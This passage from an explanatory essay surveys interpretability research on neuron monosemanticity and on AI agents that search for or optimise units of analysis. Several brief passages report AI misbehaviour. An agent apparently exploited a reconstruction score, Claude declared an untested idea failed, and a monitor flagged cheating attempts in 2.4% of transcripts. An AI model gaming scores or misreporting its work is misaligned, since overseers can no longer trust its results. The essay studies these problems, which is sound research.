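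In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare. Making the model get a fact wrong typically required changing a large number of neurons, but most of them stood for something related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed across many neurons but still readable. They later used the same neurons to look for planted behaviours in audits.

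The 1% figure depends on the lens, which could miss a second contribution that corresponds to no word the model is about to produce. Pranav Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, quotes the lens's inventors as saying that it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In his own experiments on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, injected material that the lens could not detect still affected the model, even while it denied noticing anything. The lens can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some text positions corrupt the average, and their improved version works mostly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readouts.

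The three groups' results point the same way, but they measure different things. Cammarata asks whether the things that activate a pole are related, Tigges and colleagues ask how many circuits a neuron takes part in, and Shone and Dunlap ask how many concepts it adds at one moment. A neuron that added "John" for both the Gospel question and the password-cracking question would easily pass Shone and Dunlap's test, whether or not those two topics counted as related under Cammarata's.

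Researchers at Transluce, a laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems, had already shown by November 2025 that circuits built from neurons need not be enormous. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and built a complete circuit-tracing pipeline on them. The conference version appeared at ICML in 2026. Their finding removed one of the main practical arguments for transcoders, because a circuit of neurons consists of the network's own parts and cannot follow a transcoder's shortcuts. The Transluce claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a small set of neurons can cause a behaviour even if some of them also do unrelated things elsewhere.

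### How many neurons a token needs

The most detailed challenge came on 28 November in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026). Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in a single model, but inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of the models were dense (without experts). The group capped the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

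The share fell as models grew. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. The other dense families showed the same direction with very different slopes:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
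| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

None of the dense Gemma models came near the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. That figure also left out the shared expert, an extra MLP that processes every token, which they never ablated. By inneratom-ai's calculation, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when the shared expert is included (832 of 4,608, if the shared expert has 512 neurons). When the group ranked all the active neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert could be removed too, it had to keep 12%.

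These results seriously weaken the claim that neurons are sparse enough to read, at least for explaining a whole prediction. Nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for one token, even with a perfect description of each. The results are much weaker evidence against neurons as units, because a larger model may use more neurons per token while each neuron's role remains just as well defined. Explaining one narrow behaviour may also require far fewer neurons than reproducing every prediction almost perfectly.

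Neurons are difficult to compare with dictionary entries. Anthropic's transcoder for Haiku used only about 235 entries per token, but it left more than a fifth of the MLP outputs unexplained. A fair comparison would allow both the same loss of accuracy.

### Whether the router does the sorting

Neurons inside experts may look more selective than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. Suppose a neuron would respond to both curly brackets and Korean, but the router sends only code to its expert. The neuron never receives Korean, so an auditor would call it a bracket neuron.

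inneratom-ai found signs of this in two mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons were unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar vectors, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent order in those models therefore comes from dividing the tokens into groups, and not from anything special about the neurons.

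Goodfire could answer this objection in two ways, though neither answer comes from its researchers. First, the router is part of the network, so a neuron that never receives Korean in normal use is, for practical purposes, a bracket neuron. Second, routing cannot explain the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model. Cammarata says that dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly similar in his audits. The group also has not run the routing check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. The objection applies to some of the evidence for sparse, selective neurons, but it may not apply to Goodfire's.

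### What clean neurons leave unexplained

Even if nearly all neurons were monosemantic, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. *Zoom In* used polysemantic neurons as evidence for superposition, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the two are separate. A neuron can respond to several features without superposition, for example when the features are perpendicular to one another but not aligned with neurons. The reverse, superposition without polysemantic neurons, matters more here. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in all, and they all write into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so later layers must still separate overlapping signals, even if the neurons that sent them are monosemantic.

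Combinations of neurons may also carry information that no single neuron does. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on InceptionV1 revealed curve detectors for angles that the known neurons did not cover, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Cammarata's essay reports, to the contrary, that SAE features respond several times more broadly than the neurons they are meant to clean up. Both findings could be true of different SAE features. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier for people to understand than explanations based on neurons. AlexNet lacks the improvements that Cammarata credits for legible deep layers, so he could reply that this result reflects a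 problem with older networks rather than a general one.

The choice of text is another concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asks how well the descriptions would work on jailbreaks, gibberish, the odd tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model must learn within the prompt. People most want explanations for such inputs, but these inputs may hardly affect the 2.9% figure because it is an average. testingthewaters also suggests a useful baseline, which is that an explanation should allow better predictions of the model's behaviour than reading the prompt alone.

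### The critics and Goodfire's replies

The essay drew high praise, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. It also mattered commercially, since The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

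Established researchers were less enthusiastic. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises several of their reactions, which MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay's thesis mostly a hunch, and said that the hard problems remain as hard as before. At the Alignment Research Center, Jacob Hilton put the share of a leading model's workings that people understand at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public a false picture of how far the field has come. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

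Potts spoke before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which make the hunch testable for at least one model. His other point still stands, since knowing that a neuron adds "John" does not explain how the model arrived at that answer. Hilton's percentage is hard to interpret without an agreed measure of understanding, but a complete catalogue of neuron descriptions would not refute him, because it would list the network's parts without showing how they work together.

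Cammarata conceded some of this to MIT Technology Review, saying that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. He promised technical results on modern language models, and the paper by Tigges and colleagues followed within a month. Goodfire has not answered the later objections where they appeared. Neither LessWrong post has any comments, although inneratom-ai invited Goodfire to respond. inneratom-ai also plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

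### What the agents contributed

If Cammarata is right, the episode began with a failure of automation. OpenAI's 2023 project, the largest automated study of neurons at the time, seemed to confirm that neurons were mostly illegible. Its low scores were partly due to the labelling model, whose descriptions were often too broad, and perhaps partly to GPT-2 XL itself. Because the same weak tools had examined every neuron, hundreds of thousands of labels made the view that neurons were mostly illegible look better supported instead of revealing the problem.

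People also raised the doubts that eventually led to a challenge to the decomposition. According to 雷峰网, Cammarata noticed that each improvement in the tools made apparently messy neurons clearer, and he began to wonder whether the tools were the source of the mess. People decided to reopen the old examples, look at both poles, modernise the architecture and treat the neuron as the unit. Nothing in either Goodfire publication suggests that an agent proposed any of this.

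The agents contributed afterwards, when there was a specific idea to test. They helped to trace and ablate the car circuit, and they investigated neurons and wrote the descriptions that Tigges and colleagues evaluated. Cammarata lists experiments "at agentic scale" among the advantages of studying a network directly. This supports a modest version of the optimists' claim, that agents make it less work to follow up a doubt about the units. It is much weaker evidence that agents raise such doubts themselves.

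The mistaken circuit stood for about six years after *Zoom In*. After the essay appeared in mid-October 2026, a technical companion, an independent study of neuron outputs and a comparison of 23 models followed within about six weeks. Agents presumably account for some of that speed, but the dates are weak evidence of this, because a viral essay draws attention to a question, open models are now plentiful, and measuring the loss after zeroing weak neurons takes only an ordinary program. The most useful correction, from 7.8% to 18%, required somebody to ask whether the shared expert counted.

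Work on the J-lens shows how fast agents can extend a new method. In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes six experiments on open models, including tests of when the structure forms in training and whether it transfers between models. Elie claims no expertise in the field and would never have had time to do the experiments alone. Fable, an Anthropic model, helped choose them and then ran them almost on its own. Elie also warns that the design might not make sense to an expert. This is an unusually candid account of how agents could produce results faster than qualified people can check them.

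### A mistake that agents could now spread

The most likely new error is that agents will find a common theme where none exists. An agent that must say what a neuron's inputs have in common will nearly always find something, and it can cite recursive generalisation as a plausible explanation for any inputs that don't fit. A simple control would be to shuffle together the texts that most strongly activate each of two unrelated neurons, then ask the agent to describe them as if they came from one neuron.

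Suppose that the auditing procedure finds one main job in 90% of real poles and wrongly finds one in a share f of these artificial mixtures. If it never misses a pole that really has one job, the true share t satisfies

0.90 = t + (1 − t) f

If f is 10%, t is 89%, so the estimate barely changes. If f is 60%, t falls to 75%, and if f is 85%, it falls to 33%. The published tests of prediction limit how loose a description can be, but a description that covers half of a mixture could still do better than random text.

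The biggest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons and so about 2.7 million poles. If a single description truly fit 75% of the poles but agents reported 90%, about 400,000 poles would have a single description that hid a mixture.

Agents will just as readily make the opposite error if their designers expect neurons to be polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a team of agents that assumes many neurons are polysemantic and splits each neuron's activity into components. Its explanations correlated with real activations better than those of single-pass baselines. But splitting an activation pattern into more pieces gives a description more chances to fit, so the better correlation does not show that the pieces are separate in the network. Within one year, one group used agents to show that neurons are mostly unified, another used them to split neurons into components, and both reported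 better predictions. Running both systems on the same neurons, including artificial mixtures, would show whether either can return the answer its designers did not expect.

Using neurons also removes one way to detect doubtful units. Two SAEs trained with different seeds learn somewhat different features, so an agent that compares them can see that some of its units are doubtful. Every agent that studies the same network gets the same neurons, so they could all describe those neurons one at a time and never notice a quantity that exists only in a combination of them.

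## AI agents asked to find new units of analysis

In the neuron revival, people decided to go back to neurons, and agents then described them. An agent that only describes the units it receives can't discover that the network works with something else. Researchers who distrust their units would need agents that look for better ones, which could mean any of four tasks. The tasks get harder as people settle less in advance:

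| Task | What people settle in advance | What the agent must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The units, and a concept to look for | The unit that best matches the concept |
| Improvement | The kind of unit, and a score | A method that finds higher-scoring units of that kind |
| Choice | Several rival kinds of unit | A judgement about which explains the network best |
| Invention | Only the network and what needs explaining | A kind of unit that nobody has tried |

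Agents have had some success at search and improvement. People supplied the kind of unit each time.

### Searching a dictionary

InterpAgent, the system that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built, searches for units in one loop and explains them in another. The search loop starts from groups of labelled prompts, such as Spanish and Turkish ones:

1. It records how active every dictionary entry is on every prompt, and rescales the numbers so that a few huge values don't dominate.
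2. It compresses each prompt's record to at most 200 numbers.
3. It links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours and divides the resulting graph into clusters of closely linked prompts.
4. It tests which entries are more active inside a group than outside it, corrects for the number of tests and drops small differences.
5. A language model screens the remaining entries for specificity and relevance.

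The neighbour graph follows local similarity, so it can keep together an irregular group of prompts that a simpler clustering method would split. On 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, its clusters scored 0.315 against the true languages on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. K-means scored 0.118. But the result depends heavily on the data. With 17 languages and 200 prompts per language instead of 500, the same settings produced 271 clusters and scored 0.024.

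The final screening kept only 18 of 2,453 candidates for the Romance languages and 6 of 3,394 for the Semitic languages. Such strict screening is sensible if the user wants a Spanish entry. But a judge that keeps only what fits the request will also discard entries that mark distinctions people have no word for, and those entries would be among the better clues to a new ontology.

In the explanation loop, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate an entry if its hypothesis is right and 12 similar ones that should not. It ranks rival hypotheses on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises them where they score poorly. On Gemma-2 dictionaries, a revised hypothesis ranked first for 79% of entries when Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the loop and for 83% when Claude 4 Sonnet did.

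These figures are less impressive than they sound, because each one-shot label was compared with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, a refined label ranked first only 63.5% of the time. If the refined labels were nearly identical to one another, however, the chance rate would be closer to half, and 79% would be a real gain. Comparing the one-shot label directly with the last refined one would settle whether refinement helps.

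Some corrections are convincing. A one-shot label described one entry as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the loop found that it responds to informal French. For another entry, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" fitted about equally well, so the agent flagged it as polysemantic. This is a small step towards questioning the units, but the agent can only attach several labels to such an entry and can't propose a replacement for it.

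Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran the search on MLP neurons in a small model that other researchers had trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero. Those researchers had spent about a day finding four neurons that help the model close quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of them, one for double quotes and one for single quotes, in under two minutes.

One of the two neurons the agent missed responds to both kinds of quotation mark. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando call this an expected omission, since the neuron doesn't distinguish between their prompt categories. But a general quote detector is also a good unit, and the agent missed it because nobody had made a category for quotes in general. The agent can easily search neurons instead of dictionary entries, but it still looks for the distinctions that people put into the prompts.

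In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten agents could find the best entry for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, in a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 entries. The agents wrote their own test texts and submitted one entry per concept. The overall score averages three measures: how prominently the entry activates on the concept, how well it separates the concept from similar texts, and how strongly amplifying it steers the model towards the concept.

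The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.8, while entries chosen by experts scored 85.6. Agents nearly matched the experts on separating texts (92.9 against 98.9), but their best steering score was 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts. Part of the steering gap may be due to a difference in procedure, because Tan and colleagues recalibrated the steering strength for the agents' entries but kept it fixed for the experts'. They also report that agents often designed good contrasts but then misread the measurements. Agents must submit one entry for each concept, so they get no credit for noticing that a dictionary has no good entry for it.

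### Improving dictionaries against a score

Agents are better suited to improvement, because they can use a score to check quickly whether a change helped. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, from early 2026, Chanin described leaving Claude Opus 4.6 to work overnight on SynthSAEBench, the artificial test with correlated and hierarchical features. Claude's job was to raise both F1, which here measures how well the entries' activity matches that of true features, and the average cosine between entries and true features.

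F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning. With some guidance from Chanin, it reached 0.97 within another day, matching the score of a classifier trained on the true answers. The cosine rose from 0.78 to 0.84, and it probably can't get much above 0.87 because the dictionary has only 4,096 entries for about 16,000 features.

Claude's best idea came from a 2010 paper that Chanin didn't know. An ordinary SAE encoder decides in one pass which entries are active. Claude's version makes a first guess, works out what the guess fails to explain, and corrects its scores before choosing again. Leaving out a constant offset, the steps are:

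s = Wh + b, z = TopK(s)

r = h − ĥ

s′ = s + 0.3 Wr, z′ = TopK(s′)

Here ĥ is the activation rebuilt from the first guess z. Suppose two entries have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the activation contains only the first at strength 1, and the encoder scores the activation along each entry's own direction. The scores start at 1 and 0.6. If the first guess includes both entries, the correction lowers the scores to about 0.89 and 0.42, which makes the second entry more likely to be correctly excluded.

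With more than three corrections, the SAE explained more of the variance but tracked the true features less well. Claude could see this only because the benchmark has known features. On real language models, a correction of 0.3 seemed to break the SAE, and Chanin couldn't distinguish the effect of smaller corrections from noise. He estimates that testing one change properly on a real model can cost more than $1,000.

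Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, ran a similar search on real models, where only indirect scores are available. Their agents, part of a system from the company Sakana AI, redesigned SAEs for a small Pythia model and for Gemma-2-2B. The score compares a candidate's reconstruction error E with that of the better of two standard SAEs at the same sparsity:

score = the lower of the two models' averages of log(E_standard / E_candidate)

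A candidate that halved the error in every setting would score about 0.69. A valid candidate also had to preserve the model's predictions about as well as the standard SAEs and keep at least 5% of its entries in use.

In the run that Lange and colleagues highlight, Claude Opus 5 produced an encoder that picks some entries, subtracts what they explain, picks more from the remainder and refines its choice four times. Reconstruction error fell by 29–54%, although training took about 40 times as long. But results got worse on a test that was not part of the score, which measures whether removing selected entries affects the intended concept. Lange and colleagues conclude that the gains do not establish better interpretability, and they had told the agents not to claim that they did.

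*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) had already given a reason to expect this. It found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which also choose entries based on what earlier choices left unexplained, exploit the noise from overlapping features to reconstruct better without learning the true features. Claude Opus 5 may have found the same exploit. The two agents thus tried closely related ideas, but the one whose score included the true features stopped after a single correction, while the one that optimised reconstruction had no reason to stop.

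The rules also limited the search to one kind of unit. Every candidate had to use a linear decoder, and its encoder could combine only eight permitted operations. An agent could not have proposed a circle as a unit, even if it suspected that the model stored dates on one.

Commenters on Chanin's post raised another weakness of fast search. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an agent tries 50 changes that have no effect, the best will look about 0.022 better than the original. One commenter suspects that many reported gains from automated research are noise of this kind. Chanin agrees that his experiment probably contains a lot of this noise, but thinks the method is still worth using if one idea in ten is good.

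Claude was also overconfident. In one experiment, it declared that an idea had failed when a bug in its code meant the idea had never been tested. It tended to build on whatever had worked first until Chanin pushed it towards something different. Of the five changes in the final design, the two that Chanin credits entirely to Claude both adapt published papers. Finding a forgotten algorithm in a neighbouring field is a contribution, but it falls short of inventing a new unit of analysis.

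### Units made from weights

Parameter decomposition is a human invention that shows what an agent would have to match. It divides up the weights, which do the computing, instead of the activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece reads how far the activation points along one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount of another direction, u. Suppose one piece reads a "dog" direction and another reads a "French" direction. On an English sentence about dogs, the activation has no component along the French direction, so removing all or part of the French piece should change nothing.

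That is how the method decides which pieces a network uses. A small second network predicts each piece's causal importance g on a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). Training then shrinks each piece by a random factor m:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

An essential piece keeps its full strength, and a removable one can end up anywhere between absent and intact. The loss has three aims:

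L = (error in rebuilding the weights) + β₁ (change in the network's output after shrinking) + β₂ (sum of gᵖ over all pieces)

The first term makes the pieces add up to the real network, and the second makes the importance values honest. The third, in which p is a positive constant, pushes for as few essential pieces as possible. (The full version adds another output term that shrinks the pieces of one layer at a time.)

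Shrinking pieces partially and by different amounts matters because their effects can cancel out. If one piece raises an output by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed them together would classify both as unused. Shrinking them by different amounts changes the output, which shows that they are used.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on toy networks with known mechanisms. One of these networks stores more features than it has hidden dimensions and passes them through an extra layer that copies its input. An earlier version of parameter decomposition barely worked on this network, but the new version recovered the correct mechanisms relatively easily.

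In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then applied a stricter version to a 67-million-parameter language model. Besides shrinking pieces at random, they searched for the combination of supposedly removable pieces whose shrinking did the most damage, and trained against it. They also penalised pieces that mattered on many inputs, since one piece might otherwise combine several mechanisms. The result has about 10,000 working pieces, of which about 205 matter at any one token. With random shrinking, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to 2.84.

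The most interesting pieces are in the attention layers, where they typically span several heads. Two of them together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The agents graded against published circuits received a list of whole heads, so they could not have reported such a unit.

Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition failed when they searched longer for damaging combinations. After 20 steps, the output had changed moderately, with a KL divergence of 0.83, but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. A more fundamental limitation is that *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced this family of methods, assumes that a network's mechanisms add up linearly in its weights. This is roughly true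 of the toy networks in the paper, but whether it is true of real ones remains an empirical question.

### Units with a shape

Other researchers keep to activations but treat curves and surfaces as units in their own right, so that the position on one carries the information. An activation is then a sum of points on different curves:

h ≈ γ₁(t₁) + γ₂(t₂) + …

A dictionary entry is the special case γ(t) = tv, a straight line. For the day of the year, the curve could be a circle in the plane of two perpendicular directions p and q:

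γ(t) = cos(2πt/365) p + sin(2πt/365) q

One such unit could replace all the separate arcs in an SAE's dictionary. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say one weakness of dictionaries is that they don't account for this kind of geometry, and hope parameter decomposition will help.

A curve that can bend freely will pass close to any set of points, so an agent rewarded for using few units could draw one long, tangled curve through all the data and report a perfect decomposition with a single unit. Any score for curves must therefore penalize bending, and somebody has to choose how large the penalty is.

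### Choosing between kinds of unit

Instead of inventing a new unit, an agent could compare existing ones, such as neurons, dictionary entries, pieces of weight matrices and curves. This is harder than improving one kind of unit because different kinds have no obvious common score. Bushnaq and colleagues faced this problem when comparing their pieces of weight matrices with transcoder entries. One entry in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, while each of their pieces belongs to a single matrix, so simply counting active units would be unfair. They used three counts: active units per component, active units needed to rebuild one MLP's output, and total active parameters.

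Their pieces did better on all three measures, losing less accuracy at any given sparsity. But they had trained their pieces to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to imitate each layer. When they trained and tested the methods on the same objectives, their pieces no longer had a clear lead, although they still did better when the test differed from the training. An agent that ran only the standard comparison would have reported a clear lead without finding that it depended on the difference in training objectives.

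InterpAgent could make a similar mistake by treating its results as evidence for neurons over dictionary entries. Its search found differences between prompt groups that were often ten times as large for neurons, but the neurons came from a model trained to have sparse weights and the dictionary entries came from Gemma. A fair comparison would run the search on both kinds of unit in the same model.

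An agent could carry out such comparisons today, but it would still need a reason to prefer one result over another, which depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to edit a model's weights may prefer pieces of the weights, while someone monitoring activations may do better with directions or curves.

### What agents can do in other research

Broader evidence suggests that agents do very well when somebody has already chosen the measure. Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, as scored on public benchmarks. Anthropic also gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods, and Claude's methods scored higher. Its best method for reducing deception beat the best human proposal by 20%. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, while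 Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

Claude's methods also worked on benchmarks it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is good evidence against pure overfitting. But the methods came mostly from the literature, and on sycophancy, 98% of Claude's proposals used one published technique. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts.

Gains on a benchmark don't always carry over to other settings. In an earlier experiment, weak models supervised the training of stronger ones, and the score was the share of the performance gap between them that the training closed. Anthropic reports that two researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days and that Claude agents reached 97% after five more days. According to The Decoder, the gains vanished in production. Anthropic concludes from this work that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving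 from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. In interpretability, designing an evaluation includes deciding what counts as a good unit of analysis.

Choosing experiments is closer to the skill that a search for new units would need. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. An agent with that skill could narrow down rival decompositions quickly if it could recognise a good result.

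Models seem weaker at judging which projects are worth doing. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. It estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. With 92 pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. Newer models may do better.

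Epoch AI's results from November 2026 are the most relevant to whether agents can invent new units. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. Agents with those habits would tend to return to SAEs, which dominate the literature they learned from. However, Epoch AI's tasks were not about interpretability, and an agent told to avoid known units might behave differently.

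### What could replace the proof checker

The best evidence that AI can invent comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, quoted in Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. So these systems are not inherently limited to reusing old ideas.

The proof also has a version for Lean, a program that checks every step regardless of whether the construction looks familiar, so a very strange idea can be accepted at once. A strange unit of analysis has no equivalent check, and the existing tests favor familiar ones: the judges that grade feature labels give higher scores to units with short descriptions in ordinary words, and benchmarks built from published work give higher scores to results that agree with it.

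A proof checker also needs an exact statement, and "these are the network's units" isn't one. Some claims about units can be made exact, such as the claim that no combination of the supposedly removable pieces changes the output by more than a set amount on a given list of inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues tested something like this by searching for counterexamples, and the difference between their results at 20 and 160 steps shows how misleading an unfinished search can be. A proof would cover every combination, but it would be hard to produce for a large network and would establish only that the pieces are removable on those inputs.

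Networks with planted mechanisms come closer to providing a complete check, because the experimenter knows the right answer. Experimenters have mostly planted conventional units so far, but they could also plant a circular representation, or a computation spread over several attention heads, and give the agent only a dictionary tool. If they planted a circle, an agent that reported forty good dictionary entries would fail unless it also reported that the entries were arcs of one circle. Since circles are already in the literature, this would test whether an agent can choose the right known unit more than whether it can invent a new one. It would still show whether the agent can reject the units it was given.

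For real networks, the most promising substitute is probably a prediction contest, building on the tests that assume no particular units. The agent could describe the network in any terms, within a fixed length. Someone else would choose new inputs and changes to the weights, and a separate program would use the description to predict the results. The program would need a limit on its computation, because otherwise it could run a copy of the network.

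A new kind of unit could win such a contest even if no person understood it at first. Explanations that use it would have to predict better than equally long explanations that use neurons, dictionary entries or pieces of weights, on questions its inventor had not seen. If two sets of units tied, researchers could look for an edit on which their predictions differ. Like sampling, the contest would probably miss very rare behaviour.
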